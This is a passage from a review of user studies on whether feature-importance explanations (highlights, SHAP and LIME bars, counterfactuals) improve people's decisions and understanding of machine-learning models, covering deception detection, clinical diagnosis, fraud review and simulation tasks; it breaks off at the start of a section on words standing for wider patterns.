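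Each 10-point increase in the acceptance rate adds 7.4 points of accuracy, even if the person cannot tell which predictions are wrong. At the rate for the real heatmap, a = 0.787, the formula gives 71.2% accuracy for indiscriminate acceptance. The participants reached 72.5%, only 1.3 points more. The two published figures imply that they accepted about 79% of the correct predictions and 74% of the incorrect ones.

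The choice of words did make some difference. Acceptance was 5.3 points higher with the real heatmap than with the random one (p < 0.001), which Lai and Tan take as a sign that people got useful information from the weights. Sensible-looking highlights may also be more persuasive. If participants had used the words to judge individual predictions, we would expect a clearer gap between how often they accepted correct predictions and how often they accepted incorrect ones. Lai and Tan found a statistically significant gap with the random heatmap but not with the real one.

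Other kinds of detail had a similar effect. Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that the model was 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin flip for this task. These participants still followed the model more than participants who were told nothing about its accuracy. Acceptance dropped by about 10% when the researchers added that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times".

In the main text of their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues describe the heatmaps as LIME explanations, but Lai and Tan used the weights of the support vector machine, as Guo and colleagues also note in their appendix. The highlights therefore came from global scores, although a word was highlighted only in reviews where it ranked in the top ten. How the highlights were made does not affect the gains in the table, which come from participants' recorded decisions. But the dataset did not include the original highlights,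 so Guo and colleagues had to generate new ones for a separate estimate of how much information the highlights carried.

### A placebo test with bar charts

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk to decide which of two models to trust, rather than whether to accept a prediction. The experiment included a random explanation, which works like the placebo in a drug trial by showing how much people respond to having any explanation at all.

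In each of ten trials, participants saw bar charts of feature importance for two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and had to choose the model that would be more accurate in the real world. The researchers had trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. They tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse, so the New York model counted as the correct choice.

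Some participants saw charts of SHAP values. Others saw the coefficients of a linear regression, either ridge, which keeps the coefficients small, or lasso, which also sets some of them to zero. The placebo group saw bars of random length. One version of the data had 19 features, and another had eight more.

| Bars showed | Correct, 19 features | Correct, 27 features | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
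| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge coefficients | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso coefficients | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP values | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Participants in the placebo group, who saw random bars, still chose correctly 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest that they picked the model with the smaller displayed error on the listing, although the instructions warned against it. This would have been correct in five trials out of ten with 19 features and six out of ten with 27, almost exactly matching the results. Without the placebo group, a reader would probably compare every result with 50% and conclude that SHAP values improved accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on the larger set of features, when the gain over the placebo was about 9 points.

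That is still a favourable result for SHAP, and the largest gain over a placebo in the table. But on the same data, people shown ridge coefficients did 13.5 points worse than people shown random bars. Dinu and colleagues conclude that the explanations were of marginal use and sometimes led to worse decisions. In their statistical model, the variation in difficulty between listings was also larger than almost any effect of the explanations, so different listings might have produced a different ranking of the methods.

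### When people are as good as the model

Accepting more predictions is a good strategy only if the model is usually right when the person would have been wrong. This was true in the hotel study because the model was far more accurate than the participants. Many other favourable studies had the same imbalance. Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier tasks, including one on predicting house prices, where the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model and its explanations, and $200,000 for the model alone. They found that people and the model together did not outperform both people alone and the model alone in any of the eight, and name a 2005 study of book recommendations as a possible exception.

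They therefore designed experiments in which following the model blindly would not be the best strategy. They recruited 1,626 participants from Mechanical Turk and used three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering questions from the American law school admission test. For each review task, they chose 50 reviews so that the model was right on 84%, close to people's accuracy without the model in a pilot. To reward people for doing better than the model, they paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%.

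The comparison group saw the model's prediction and its confidence, a percentage for how likely the prediction was to be right. Other groups also saw the words that LIME identified as most important for the prediction. Each group had about 100 participants.

For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the model's prediction and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was complementary performance. Adding highlights gave 88%, which was not significantly different (p = 0.24). The other two tasks showed the same pattern, but the explanations for the law school questions were short arguments written by people, so that task is not evidence about feature importance.

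In the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, highlighting the words for the predicted label changed accuracy by 0.01 for book reviews (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.02) and by −0.01 for beer reviews (−0.02 to 0.00). These intervals rule out anything like the 10-point gain in the hotel study. Highlighting words for both labels in beer reviews slightly reduced accuracy (−0.02, with an interval from −0.03 to −0.01).

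An average effect near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. On beer reviews, highlights made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With invented numbers, if highlights add 1 point of accuracy on the 84% of reviews that the model gets right and subtract 5 points on the other 16%, the net effect is 0.84 − 0.80 = +0.04 points, too small for an experiment to detect. In the hotel study, highlights could greatly increase acceptance of correct predictions because people could not judge the reviews themselves. People who can judge a beer review already agree with most of the correct predictions, so more persuasive highlights improve their accuracy little when the model is right and reduce it more when the model is wrong.

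Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong, people who saw highlights were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that people could easily recognise most of the model's errors on books. They suggest that participants, who learned the right answer after every review, noticed obvious mistakes and came to rely on the model less. This is speculation after the fact, but it fits with the finding that participants judging book reviews were the most likely to say they had ignored the model's help.

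The researchers also tried to reduce overreliance with an "adaptive" display. It highlighted only the words supporting the predicted label when the model was confident, and added the words supporting the opposite label when the model's confidence fell below about 89%. This made people less likely to follow the model's uncertain predictions, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. To do better, they would have had to know which uncertain predictions to reject, and then judge those reviews correctly themselves. Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases chosen by one of the researchers did not significantly change accuracy either, so low-quality highlights are probably not the main reason for the null result.

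On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the adaptive display with hand-picked phrases nevertheless rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. Judged by these ratings alone, the display would have seemed successful.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, also tried to keep people and the model close in ability. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight census attributes, such as age and occupation. To help them, the researchers showed how many out of ten people with each attribute earned more than that amount. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the model's, then chose between the two if the answers differed, so the researchers could count how often people switched.

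Showing participants the model's confidence made them switch more often when that confidence was above 80%. Designers want explanations to have this effect, so that people trust a model more when it is more likely to be right. Participants who saw a bar chart of Shapley values switched about equally often at every level of confidence, as did those who saw neither the chart nor the confidence. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.457).

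However, only nine people saw the bar charts, and the other two groups in this comparison were just as small. A comparison this small could easily miss a useful improvement, so it is much weaker evidence against explanations than the study by Bansal and colleagues. The result for confidence scores is more informative because it came from an experiment with 72 people. The scores helped people judge when to trust the model, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. The cases that the model was unsure about were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. Knowing when to doubt a prediction therefore helped them little, because their own answers were no better on average.

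Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results on decisions with AI assistance, roughly half of which involved explanations. It found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions, which agrees with the experiments that compared explanations with a bare prediction or a confidence score. But a meta-analysis like this averages over different kinds of explanation, and over tasks people do well and tasks they do very badly. The result is a reason to expect little from adding highlights to a new system, but it doesn't prove that highlights never help.

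### Professionals with real cases

Most of these participants had no special knowledge of the task, and experts would plausibly get more from an explanation. A doctor, for example, knows which symptoms matter and might notice when a model relies on the wrong ones.

In an early study, five anaesthetists reviewed data from past operations and tried to predict when a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. The model alone scored 0.81. As Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, no group saw the predictions without the explanations. The study is therefore good evidence that the system helped anaesthetists, but it doesn't show whether the explanations contributed.

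In a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested how clinicians make diagnoses when some of the AI predictions they see come from deliberately biased models. According to The Hospitalist, clinicians in 13 American states judged nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and had to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions without them.

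Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises the results. Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model and its explanations than without any AI. With a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm. The 4.4-point gain, like the anaesthetists' result, comes from a comparison with no AI, so it does not show how much the explanations contributed. The biased-model result is a better test of the explanations because the study compared biased predictions with and without them.

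The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that showed biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have been enough for clinicians to see that something was wrong. The researchers who used LIME to discover that a classifier relied on the word "Posting" had similar evidence, but they were looking for faults in the model and could check its training data, while the clinicians were trying to diagnose patients. An explanation that is good enough for debugging may therefore still fail to protect the people who use the model.

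In a 2024 study, Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with professional fraud analysts at a large online retailer. The retailer's model scores each transaction from 0 to 1,000, and the system automatically approves most low-scoring transactions and declines high-scoring ones. The analysts mainly review the transactions in between, which they can approve, decline or pass to a more senior colleague.

Three analysts each used displays that gave different amounts of help, and together they reviewed 500 real transactions with each display. The explanations showed the six most important features, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. The researchers computed these explanations with LIME and with two methods for tree-based models, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. They also tested two placebos, one showing randomly chosen features and the other showing plainly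 irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

Missing a fraud costs the retailer more than blocking a genuine customer, so accuracy is not its main concern. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned. In their main calculation, a missed fraud costs three times the value of the transaction, and a wrongly blocked purchase costs 0.8 times its value.

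| Shown with the transaction | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Model's score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
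| Score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

With the score alone, analysts made each decision almost 30 seconds faster, and their accuracy rose by about 6 points. The accuracy gain came from fewer false alarms. Analysts still caught about the same share of frauds as before, so the revenue lost hardly changed.

Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, revenue or the number of cases that analysts passed on. Analysts caught a lower share of frauds with explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant either. However, TreeSHAP made analysts about 16 seconds slower per decision than the score alone, and TreeInterpreter made them about 14 seconds slower. The analysts spent time on the explanations, so the lack of benefit can't be because they ignored them entirely.

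An earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues, with the same three analysts and the same three explanation methods, found that explanations improved accuracy. Half of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the later experiment, and analysts could not pass a case on. It also had fewer transactions per display and no placebos. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all of this at once, so it is unclear which change made the benefit disappear. Their design is closer to the analysts' real work, so it is a better guide to whether the retailer should show explanations.

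The study had only three participants, though they were all the analysts the retailer had for this work. They saw the displays in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last, so some of the slowdown may have come from getting used to explanations. The study is decent evidence that these explanations brought no large benefit to these analysts, but it can't rule out a small one.

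The explanations made the analysts more confident but no more accurate. The share of cases in which they reported being sure of their decision was over 10 percentage points higher than with the score alone. This is a risk in fraud detection, where an analyst who feels sure has less reason to ask a senior colleague. Explanations don't always have this effect. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that people who had an AI's predictions were slightly more confident than people who had no AI, but found no evidence that explanations increased confidence.

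### What an explanation can add to a prediction

A proof by Guo and colleagues helps explain these results. A feature importance explanation comes entirely from the input and the model, so an ideal decision-maker who has the input and the prediction, and knows how inputs, predictions and true labels are related, would decide just as well without it. The explanation adds no new evidence about whether a hotel review is fake, so it can help only people who have trouble using the evidence they already have.

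People do have such trouble, so explanations can still be useful despite the proof. But the proof is a reason to check two things before running an experiment: how much better people could do with the information in the input, and how much of that possible improvement the explanation could supply, given what people's decisions already take into account.

For hotel reviews, decisions could still improve a lot. Guo and colleagues estimate that people who saw the prediction without an explanation achieved only about a fifth of the improvement over guessing that the text made possible. The real heatmaps and the similar reviews could by themselves supply between 26% and 39% of the remaining improvement. For beer and book reviews, most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues say that using their method beforehand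 would have predicted the null result.

That claim needs testing on new experiments, because the method has been applied to only two studies, both with results that were already known. The estimates also depend on grouping similar texts, since no two reviews are identical. The practical advice is still easy to follow. A designer can first test people without explanations, and if they already do about as well as an explanation would allow, there is little point in adding one.

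Even when decisions could be improved, an explanation helps only if people can use it. Human–AI interaction researchers Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the model's answer. If an explanation highlights a sentence in which a reviewer pours a beer down the sink, readers can be fairly sure the review is negative, but highlighting "my" in a hotel review doesn't help them check the model's answer.

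Guo and colleagues think this condition is too strict. An explanation could help without proving anything if some explanations tend to accompany correct predictions and others errors. For example, a person could compare the highlighted features with those she thinks matter and trust the prediction more when they agree. They concede that this requires some prior knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the label has no basis for judging either the prediction or the explanation.

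Both sides can explain why highlights did so little to help people recognise wrong predictions in the hotel study. Most people do not know that fake reviews use "my" and "I" more often, so they cannot use these words to verify the answer or compare them with their own expectations. Comparing can also mislead people who do have expectations. A reader who sees "problems" highlighted for a "positive" prediction might reject the prediction because the word looks like a mistake, although there is a good reason for the model to use it.

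The fall in the clinicians' accuracy is harder to explain on either view, since they knew enough medicine to recognise that bone density was irrelevant. They may not have looked closely at the explanations, or they may not have realised that an irrelevant feature was a reason to distrust the diagnosis. The fall in accuracy does not show which. Studies that record what people look at, or ask them before they decide to state what the model relied on, would be more informative than another comparison of accuracies.

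How useful people find an explanation is a poor measure of whether it improves their decisions. Among participants in the hotel study who saw the prediction with a heatmap, those who found the hints useful were significantly more accurate than those who didn't. But reading the explanation may not have caused the difference. Participants who followed the model more often would also have been more accurate, and they may have been more inclined to call its hints useful.

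Lai and Tan propose teaching people what the highlights mean before they start, with tutorials or short written explanations of why the important words matter. The fraud analysts interviewed by Amarasinghe and colleagues asked for something similar. They wanted more context for the highlighted features, such as how these had related to past decisions, so that they could learn over time when to trust them. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that relevant information was easier to find, which would at least save them time.

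## Do people understand the model better after seeing the scores?

Signed importance scores make a model's output much easier to predict while the scores are on the screen. When researchers remove them, the benefit shrinks and sometimes disappears. Unsigned scores help less, and in one experiment people did worse with them than with no explanation. How well people feel they understand the model is a poor guide to how well they can predict its output.

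An auditor who suspects that a loan model treats some applicants unfairly needs to predict its output, including its mistakes. Most experiments on how well people understand a model test this ability with some form of forward simulation.

### Clearer to read, worse on the test

In *LEAFAGE*, Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018) present a method that explains a prediction with importance scores, with similar examples from the training data, or with both. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to imagine buying a house and having an AI that rated houses as low or high in value from five features, such as living area and number of bathrooms. The 86 participants who passed the attention checks saw forty houses with the AI's predictions. Some predictions came with a bar chart of importance scores, some with a table of similar houses, some with both and some with neither.

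Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that they understood how the system had made its prediction. The average rating was significantly higher with the bar chart (3.92) than with no explanation (3.66). Participants then predicted the system's output for another, similar house. On this test, the average score was significantly lower with the bar chart (7.20) than with no explanation (8.40). (The paper doesn't state the maximum score, but forty houses shared among four displays would make it ten.) Of the single displays, the one showing similar houses had the highest averages for both the rating (4.07) and the test (8.83), but its test score was not significantly higher than with no explanation.

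The bars showed only the size of each feature's contribution. A long bar for living area didn't show whether the area had pushed the prediction towards "high" or "low", and participants complained that they couldn't tell what value of a feature would change the result. This explains why the bars didn't help, but not why they did harm. The harm may have come from the test, in which the new house resembled the one participants had just seen. Repeating the AI's last answer was probably a good strategy, and people with no explanation had little reason to do anything else. But someone who had just learned that living area matters most might change her answer because of a small difference in area. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that the test was too simple to show what people gained from the better explanations.

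### Naming a feature, or naming what would change the result

A counterfactual explanation addresses the participants' complaint by stating a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared this kind of explanation with simply naming a feature. The study's 127 participants predicted the output of a fictional app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units drunk, body weight, duration of drinking, gender and whether the person had a full stomach.

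One group was told, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five. Another group was told that John was over the limit because he drank five units. Warren and colleagues call this a causal explanation, and it contains about as much information as a highlight on a single feature. The control group was told only that John was over the limit. Each participant practised on 40 cases, seeing the right answer and any explanation after each, and then predicted the output for 40 new cases without seeing answers or explanations.

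Over both phases, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% in the control group. Only the difference between counterfactuals and the control group was significant. The differences between groups did not detectably change after the explanations stopped, so people seem to have kept what little they had learned. With practice, accuracy also rose between the two phases for gender and stomach-fullness, which have only two values each, but not for the three numerical features. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on this pattern.

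Participants were significantly less satisfied with the causal explanations than with the counterfactual ones, and trusted the app less. The control group also gave slightly higher ratings than the causal group, but that difference was not significant. This is the reverse of the house experiment, where participants found the importance scores helpful but did worse on the test with them. Warren and colleagues suggest that the causal explanations disappointed people because they added no new information, since John's five units were already on the screen. A bar chart of importance scores does look like new information, which may be why people found it helpful.

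### How people read the bars

Researchers have often guessed at why explanations fail without testing the guess. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal suggested that their explanations were poor or that people could not remember all the examples. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found in several large experiments that explanations can even make people worse at noticing a model's mistakes. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, cite both studies and argue that researchers should find out what people do with an explanation.

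They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from five features, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. Some students saw a signed display, with blue bars for features that pushed towards one label and red bars for features that pushed towards the other. Others saw an unsigned display, which showed how strongly each feature supported the model's prediction but not which label the model had predicted. It also left out the effects of features that counted against the prediction.

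With signed bars, everyone did the same thing. They roughly added up the bars and chose the colour with the larger total. With unsigned bars, students used several strategies:

- Some remembered earlier cases that had similar values on the features with the longest bars.
- Some worked out from memory which way each feature pushed, and then added up the bars.
- Some looked for patterns in the bars alone, such as one feature having a longer bar than another, and ignored the feature values. This is a mistake, because the importance of a feature depends on its value.

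Students without explanations picked one or two features that seemed to go with a label and ignored the rest. A few who had the bars found them confusing and went back to doing this.

The main experiment had 335 online participants. The researchers excluded another 165 people, a third of all recruits, for failing simple questions about how to read the screen, so the results describe people who can read such charts. Each participant worked with one kind of display and one dataset: incomes, forest types or wine quality. They practised on ten cases with feedback, then predicted the model's output for further cases, sometimes with the bars and sometimes without. Later they repeated the whole procedure. Guessing between the two labels would be right half the time.

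| What participants saw | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bars at any point | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Unsigned bars in practice, none in the test | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Signed bars in practice, none in the test | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Unsigned bars in practice and test | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed bars in practice and test | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |

For the forest, participants were almost always right when they could see the signed bars and barely better than guessing when they couldn't. The bars were SHAP values, and adding them up more or less gives the prediction. A high score with the bars visible shows that people can read the chart, so the tests without bars are a better measure of what they have learned about the model.

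On those tests for the income and wine datasets, people who had practised with bars did 5 to 11 points better than people who had never seen any. There was no gain for the forest dataset. Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe the general trend as lasting learning from earlier explanations, but note that statistical significance varied between datasets. The groups with bars also predicted each practice case twice, first without the bars and then with them, so some of their gain may come from spending longer on each case.

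### Working out people's strategies from their answers

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then wrote each strategy as a small computer model of a person, which they call CoAX, and checked which one best matched each participant's answers. The models build on instance-based learning, a theory that people decide by recalling similar cases. Each remembered case gets a weight:

weight = e^(−α × d) / √t

Here d is the distance between the remembered case and the new one, t is the time since the person saw the remembered case, and α sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A case seen four times as long ago gets half the weight, and the simulated person forgets very old cases altogether. The chance of answering "Type 1" is the share of the total weight that belongs to remembered cases of Type 1. The strategies differ in whether d is based on the same few features every time, the features with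 the longest bars in the current case, or the lengths of the bars themselves.

The adding strategy uses a different formula:

probability of answering "Type 1" = 1 / (1 + e^(−ζ × (a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + a₅y₅)))

Each a is the length of a bar, and each y is +1 or −1, depending on which way the person thinks the feature pushes. ζ sets how strongly the total affects the answer. People can read the directions off the screen when the bars are signed, but have to recall them from similar cases when the bars are unsigned.

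When participants had unsigned bars in the test, a strategy of adding up the bars fitted best for 37–39% of sessions, depending on the dataset, and a strategy of ignoring them fitted best for 22–35%. Participants who added up the bars were the most accurate, and those who ignored them were generally among the least accurate. Of the people who had practised with signed bars, only 32–65% kept adding from memory once the bars were gone.

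These percentages are estimates, since the researchers inferred each strategy from only 18 answers. They left 14.2% of participants out of the comparison of strategies because random guessing was the best match for their answers. CoAX predicted people's answers better than three standard machine learning models. But on a measure that penalises complicated models, a small neural network did better for signed bars (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better). It's also unclear whether adding up the bars makes people more accurate, because careful participants might be more likely both to add them up and to get the answer right.

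Still, it seems right that an explanation meant to help people predict the model should show the direction of each effect, since readers otherwise have to guess it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose topics on which people have few firm expectations. With product reviews, though, most readers who saw "problems" highlighted without a sign would wrongly assume that it counted towards "negative".

### Do more faithful explanations help people more?

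Earlier studies did not clearly show that an explanation is less useful when it misdescribes the model, although it ought to be. Baer and colleagues cite a study by Colin and colleagues in which people learned to predict the output of image classifiers from heatmaps. There was no clear link between how well people predicted the output and how faithful the heatmaps were on automatic measures. However, the study compared heatmaps from different methods, which also differ in how they look, and people can often recognise what is in an image without any heatmap.

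Baer and colleagues avoided both problems in their experiment with a simulated AI. Each curve wandered at random, with an extra peak (Class A) or valley (Class B) added. The random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed the highlighting to know which one determined the class. For one group, the highlighting covered exactly the added peak or valley. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the added peak or valley.

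Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. The highlighting stayed on the screen. It marked where to look but not whether there was a peak or a valley, so unlike signed bars, it didn't reveal the answer. Afterwards, participants described in their own words what the AI used.

| Highlighting in the right place | Predictions correct | Named the right pattern |
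|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 people |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 people |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 people |

Here, faithfulness clearly affected accuracy, which was significantly lower at 70% and 55% faithfulness than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

Baer and colleagues infer a threshold between 100% and 70% from the results, because making the highlighting even worse had no further effect. This is possible, but people in the 70% group were already so close to guessing that they could hardly do worse, so a gradual decline that stops at chance would produce much the same numbers. The study also had no group without highlighting, so it can't show whether misplaced highlighting is worse than none.

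In the 100% group, which saw perfect highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others were near chance. Of those 23, only 12 named the peaks and valleys. Nine described something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have recognised the pattern without being able to put it into words, so written descriptions can understate what people understand. Others may have learned a way of answering that worked without understanding why, so predictions can overstate it.

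Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting, for example by writing that the AI looked at the "hot areas". They were right about where the AI looked, but they wrote nothing about the shape of the curve and had not learned what the AI was detecting there.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding would have hidden most of these differences. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of the 70% group and 37% of the 55% group, although nobody in either of those groups got more than 75% of the predictions right.

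### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overestimate their understanding of many things besides AI. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people were confident they knew how crossbows or tides work, but rated their understanding lower after trying to explain them. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of a system feel that they know how it works. Importance scores could easily encourage the same feeling, because they show which features a model uses but not how the features combine.

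Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether Shapley values produce the illusion. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a random forest's prediction of the default risk. Cells were red if the detail raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger Shapley values. Participants could also load more requests or make up an applicant and see the prediction.

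Forty people took part with a moderator present and 107 took part online. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points. The researchers explained that 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant also knowing the effects of individual values and their interactions.

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
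| After exploring the Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, people chose which of five ranges a prediction would fall into, and in the other two, they chose which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. They got an average of 2.85 right with a moderator and 2.66 online, while guessing would give 1.86. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the Shapley values. Chromik and colleagues conclude that people do overestimate how well they understand the model from these explanations.

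The moderated group supports this conclusion better than the online group. In the original experiments, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding when they tried to explain how something worked. The moderated group did the same, but the online group's ratings hardly changed until participants saw their results. That later drop is weaker evidence, because almost anyone who learns that they got about three out of eight questions right will think less of their understanding, whatever the subject.

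The wording of the scale may also explain part of the drop. The average rating of 4.75 meant only a little more than knowing which features matter most, and the colours did show that. The test was harder because participants had to combine the effects of seven features into a percentage, so someone could have given an honest rating and still failed.

Shapley values can't be the whole cause either. Online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing predictions without any explanation, and the Shapley values added less than half a point. Everyone had seen the Shapley values before taking the test, so the study also doesn't show how much the values contributed to people's actual understanding.

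### What readers add to a chart

Someone can also read a chart correctly and then draw conclusions it does not support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw explanations of models that predict someone's risk of a disease. The explanations were a bar chart of global feature importance, a map of how the prediction changes with two features, a counterfactual explanation, and the model itself, which was either a logistic regression or a decision tree.

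For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. The bar chart, for example, showed whether glucose was the most important feature, but not whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk, because the bars did not show the direction of each feature's effect.

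The explanation gave people enough information to judge one of the statements, and 68% judged it correctly with the bar chart, compared with 85% with the map, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. The explanation did not give enough information to judge the other statement. People recognised this most often with the counterfactual, but only 39% did so. They did significantly worse with the bar chart: the coefficients in the researchers' statistical analysis imply that about 20% were right, while choosing at random among the three answers would give 33%. People who misread the bar chart in this way were also more confident than those who recognised its limits.

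Some of this may come from the choice of statements, since each explanation was paired with only one statement that it did not settle as true or false. Some people also probably answered "true" because they know that being overweight raises the risk of diabetes, even though they were told to judge by the explanation. But readers outside an experiment will also fill in whatever a chart leaves out with what they already believe. Their conclusion will usually be right for body mass index, but it would be wrong for the word "problems" in a product review, and they would have no reason to doubt it.

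Forward simulation and rating scales would not reliably catch this kind of error. A person can predict most outputs correctly while holding a false belief about one feature, and someone who is sure of a false belief will report that she understands. Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers state the limits of an explanation openly or add a second explanation that covers what is missing. For a bar chart of global importance, the designer could add a one-line note that the bars do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

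## Why do features that predict well puzzle people?

Readers who fill the gaps in a chart with what they already believe will sometimes find that the chart contradicts them. A feature can be predictive and still look wrong for at least six reasons:

| Feature | What the model predicts | Why the feature puzzles people |
|---|---|---|
| "problems" | Positive product reviews | Customers use the word in ways its meaning doesn't suggest |
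| "Chicago" | Fake hotel reviews | The word is one example of a wider pattern |
| Asthma | Survival of pneumonia | Something unrecorded happens between the feature and the outcome |
| Age | A disease linked to blood pressure | The model uses the feature to correct another one |
| "Posting" | Posts about atheism | The link comes from how the data were collected, or from chance |
| "Gtp" | Smoking | Most people don't know what the feature is |

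A bar chart would show all of these features the same way, as labeled bars, even though some belong in the model and others are a reason to repair it.

### Words that customers use in unexpected ways

A classifier that counts words learns who uses a word, which can be quite different from what the word means. Suppose that 12 of 100 positive reviews and 8 of 100 negative reviews contain "problems". Of the 20 reviews with the word, 12 (60%) are positive, so the word is evidence of a positive review. If it were the model's only feature, with the value 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, a logistic regression would give it the coefficient

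log(12/8) − log(88/92) ≈ 0.45

which multiplies the odds of "positive" by about 1.6.

People expect the opposite because they think about what the word means. Suppose that all 8 negative reviews that use the word complain of a problem, 2 of the positive ones mention a problem with an older product, and the other 10 say something like "no problems". Then half of the 20 reviews do report a problem. The classifier is still right to count the word as praise, because 92 of the 100 negative reviews complain in other words.

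The phrases that Qu and colleagues found in real reviews are consistent with this explanation. "Problems" occurs in "no more problems" and "without any problems" in positive reviews, and in "problems with" and "problems since" in negative ones. The classifier can't tell these phrases apart because its input contains only single words. That input may not have included "no" at all, since the researchers removed stop words (very common words that carry little meaning on their own), and standard lists of these include "no". If their list did too, "no problems" was reduced to "problems".

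"Fit" counts towards "negative" in reviews of car parts because customers mention it mainly when a part did not fit. Qu and colleagues explain that buyers expect parts to fit, so satisfied customers have no reason to mention it. Interaction scores for pairs of words would help with "no problems", but Qu and colleagues think these scores resolve only simple cases such as negation. Part of the reason "fit" counts towards "negative" is that satisfied customers leave it out, which a reader can't see in any single review.

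The classifier for car product reviews counts "minutes" towards "positive", while the one for pet product reviews counts it towards "negative". Car owners write that a part took "5 minutes to install", while pet owners write that a toy "broke within minutes". Both classifiers are correct about their own customers, but someone who knew only the dictionary meaning of "minutes" could not have predicted either result.

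### A word that stands for a wider pattern

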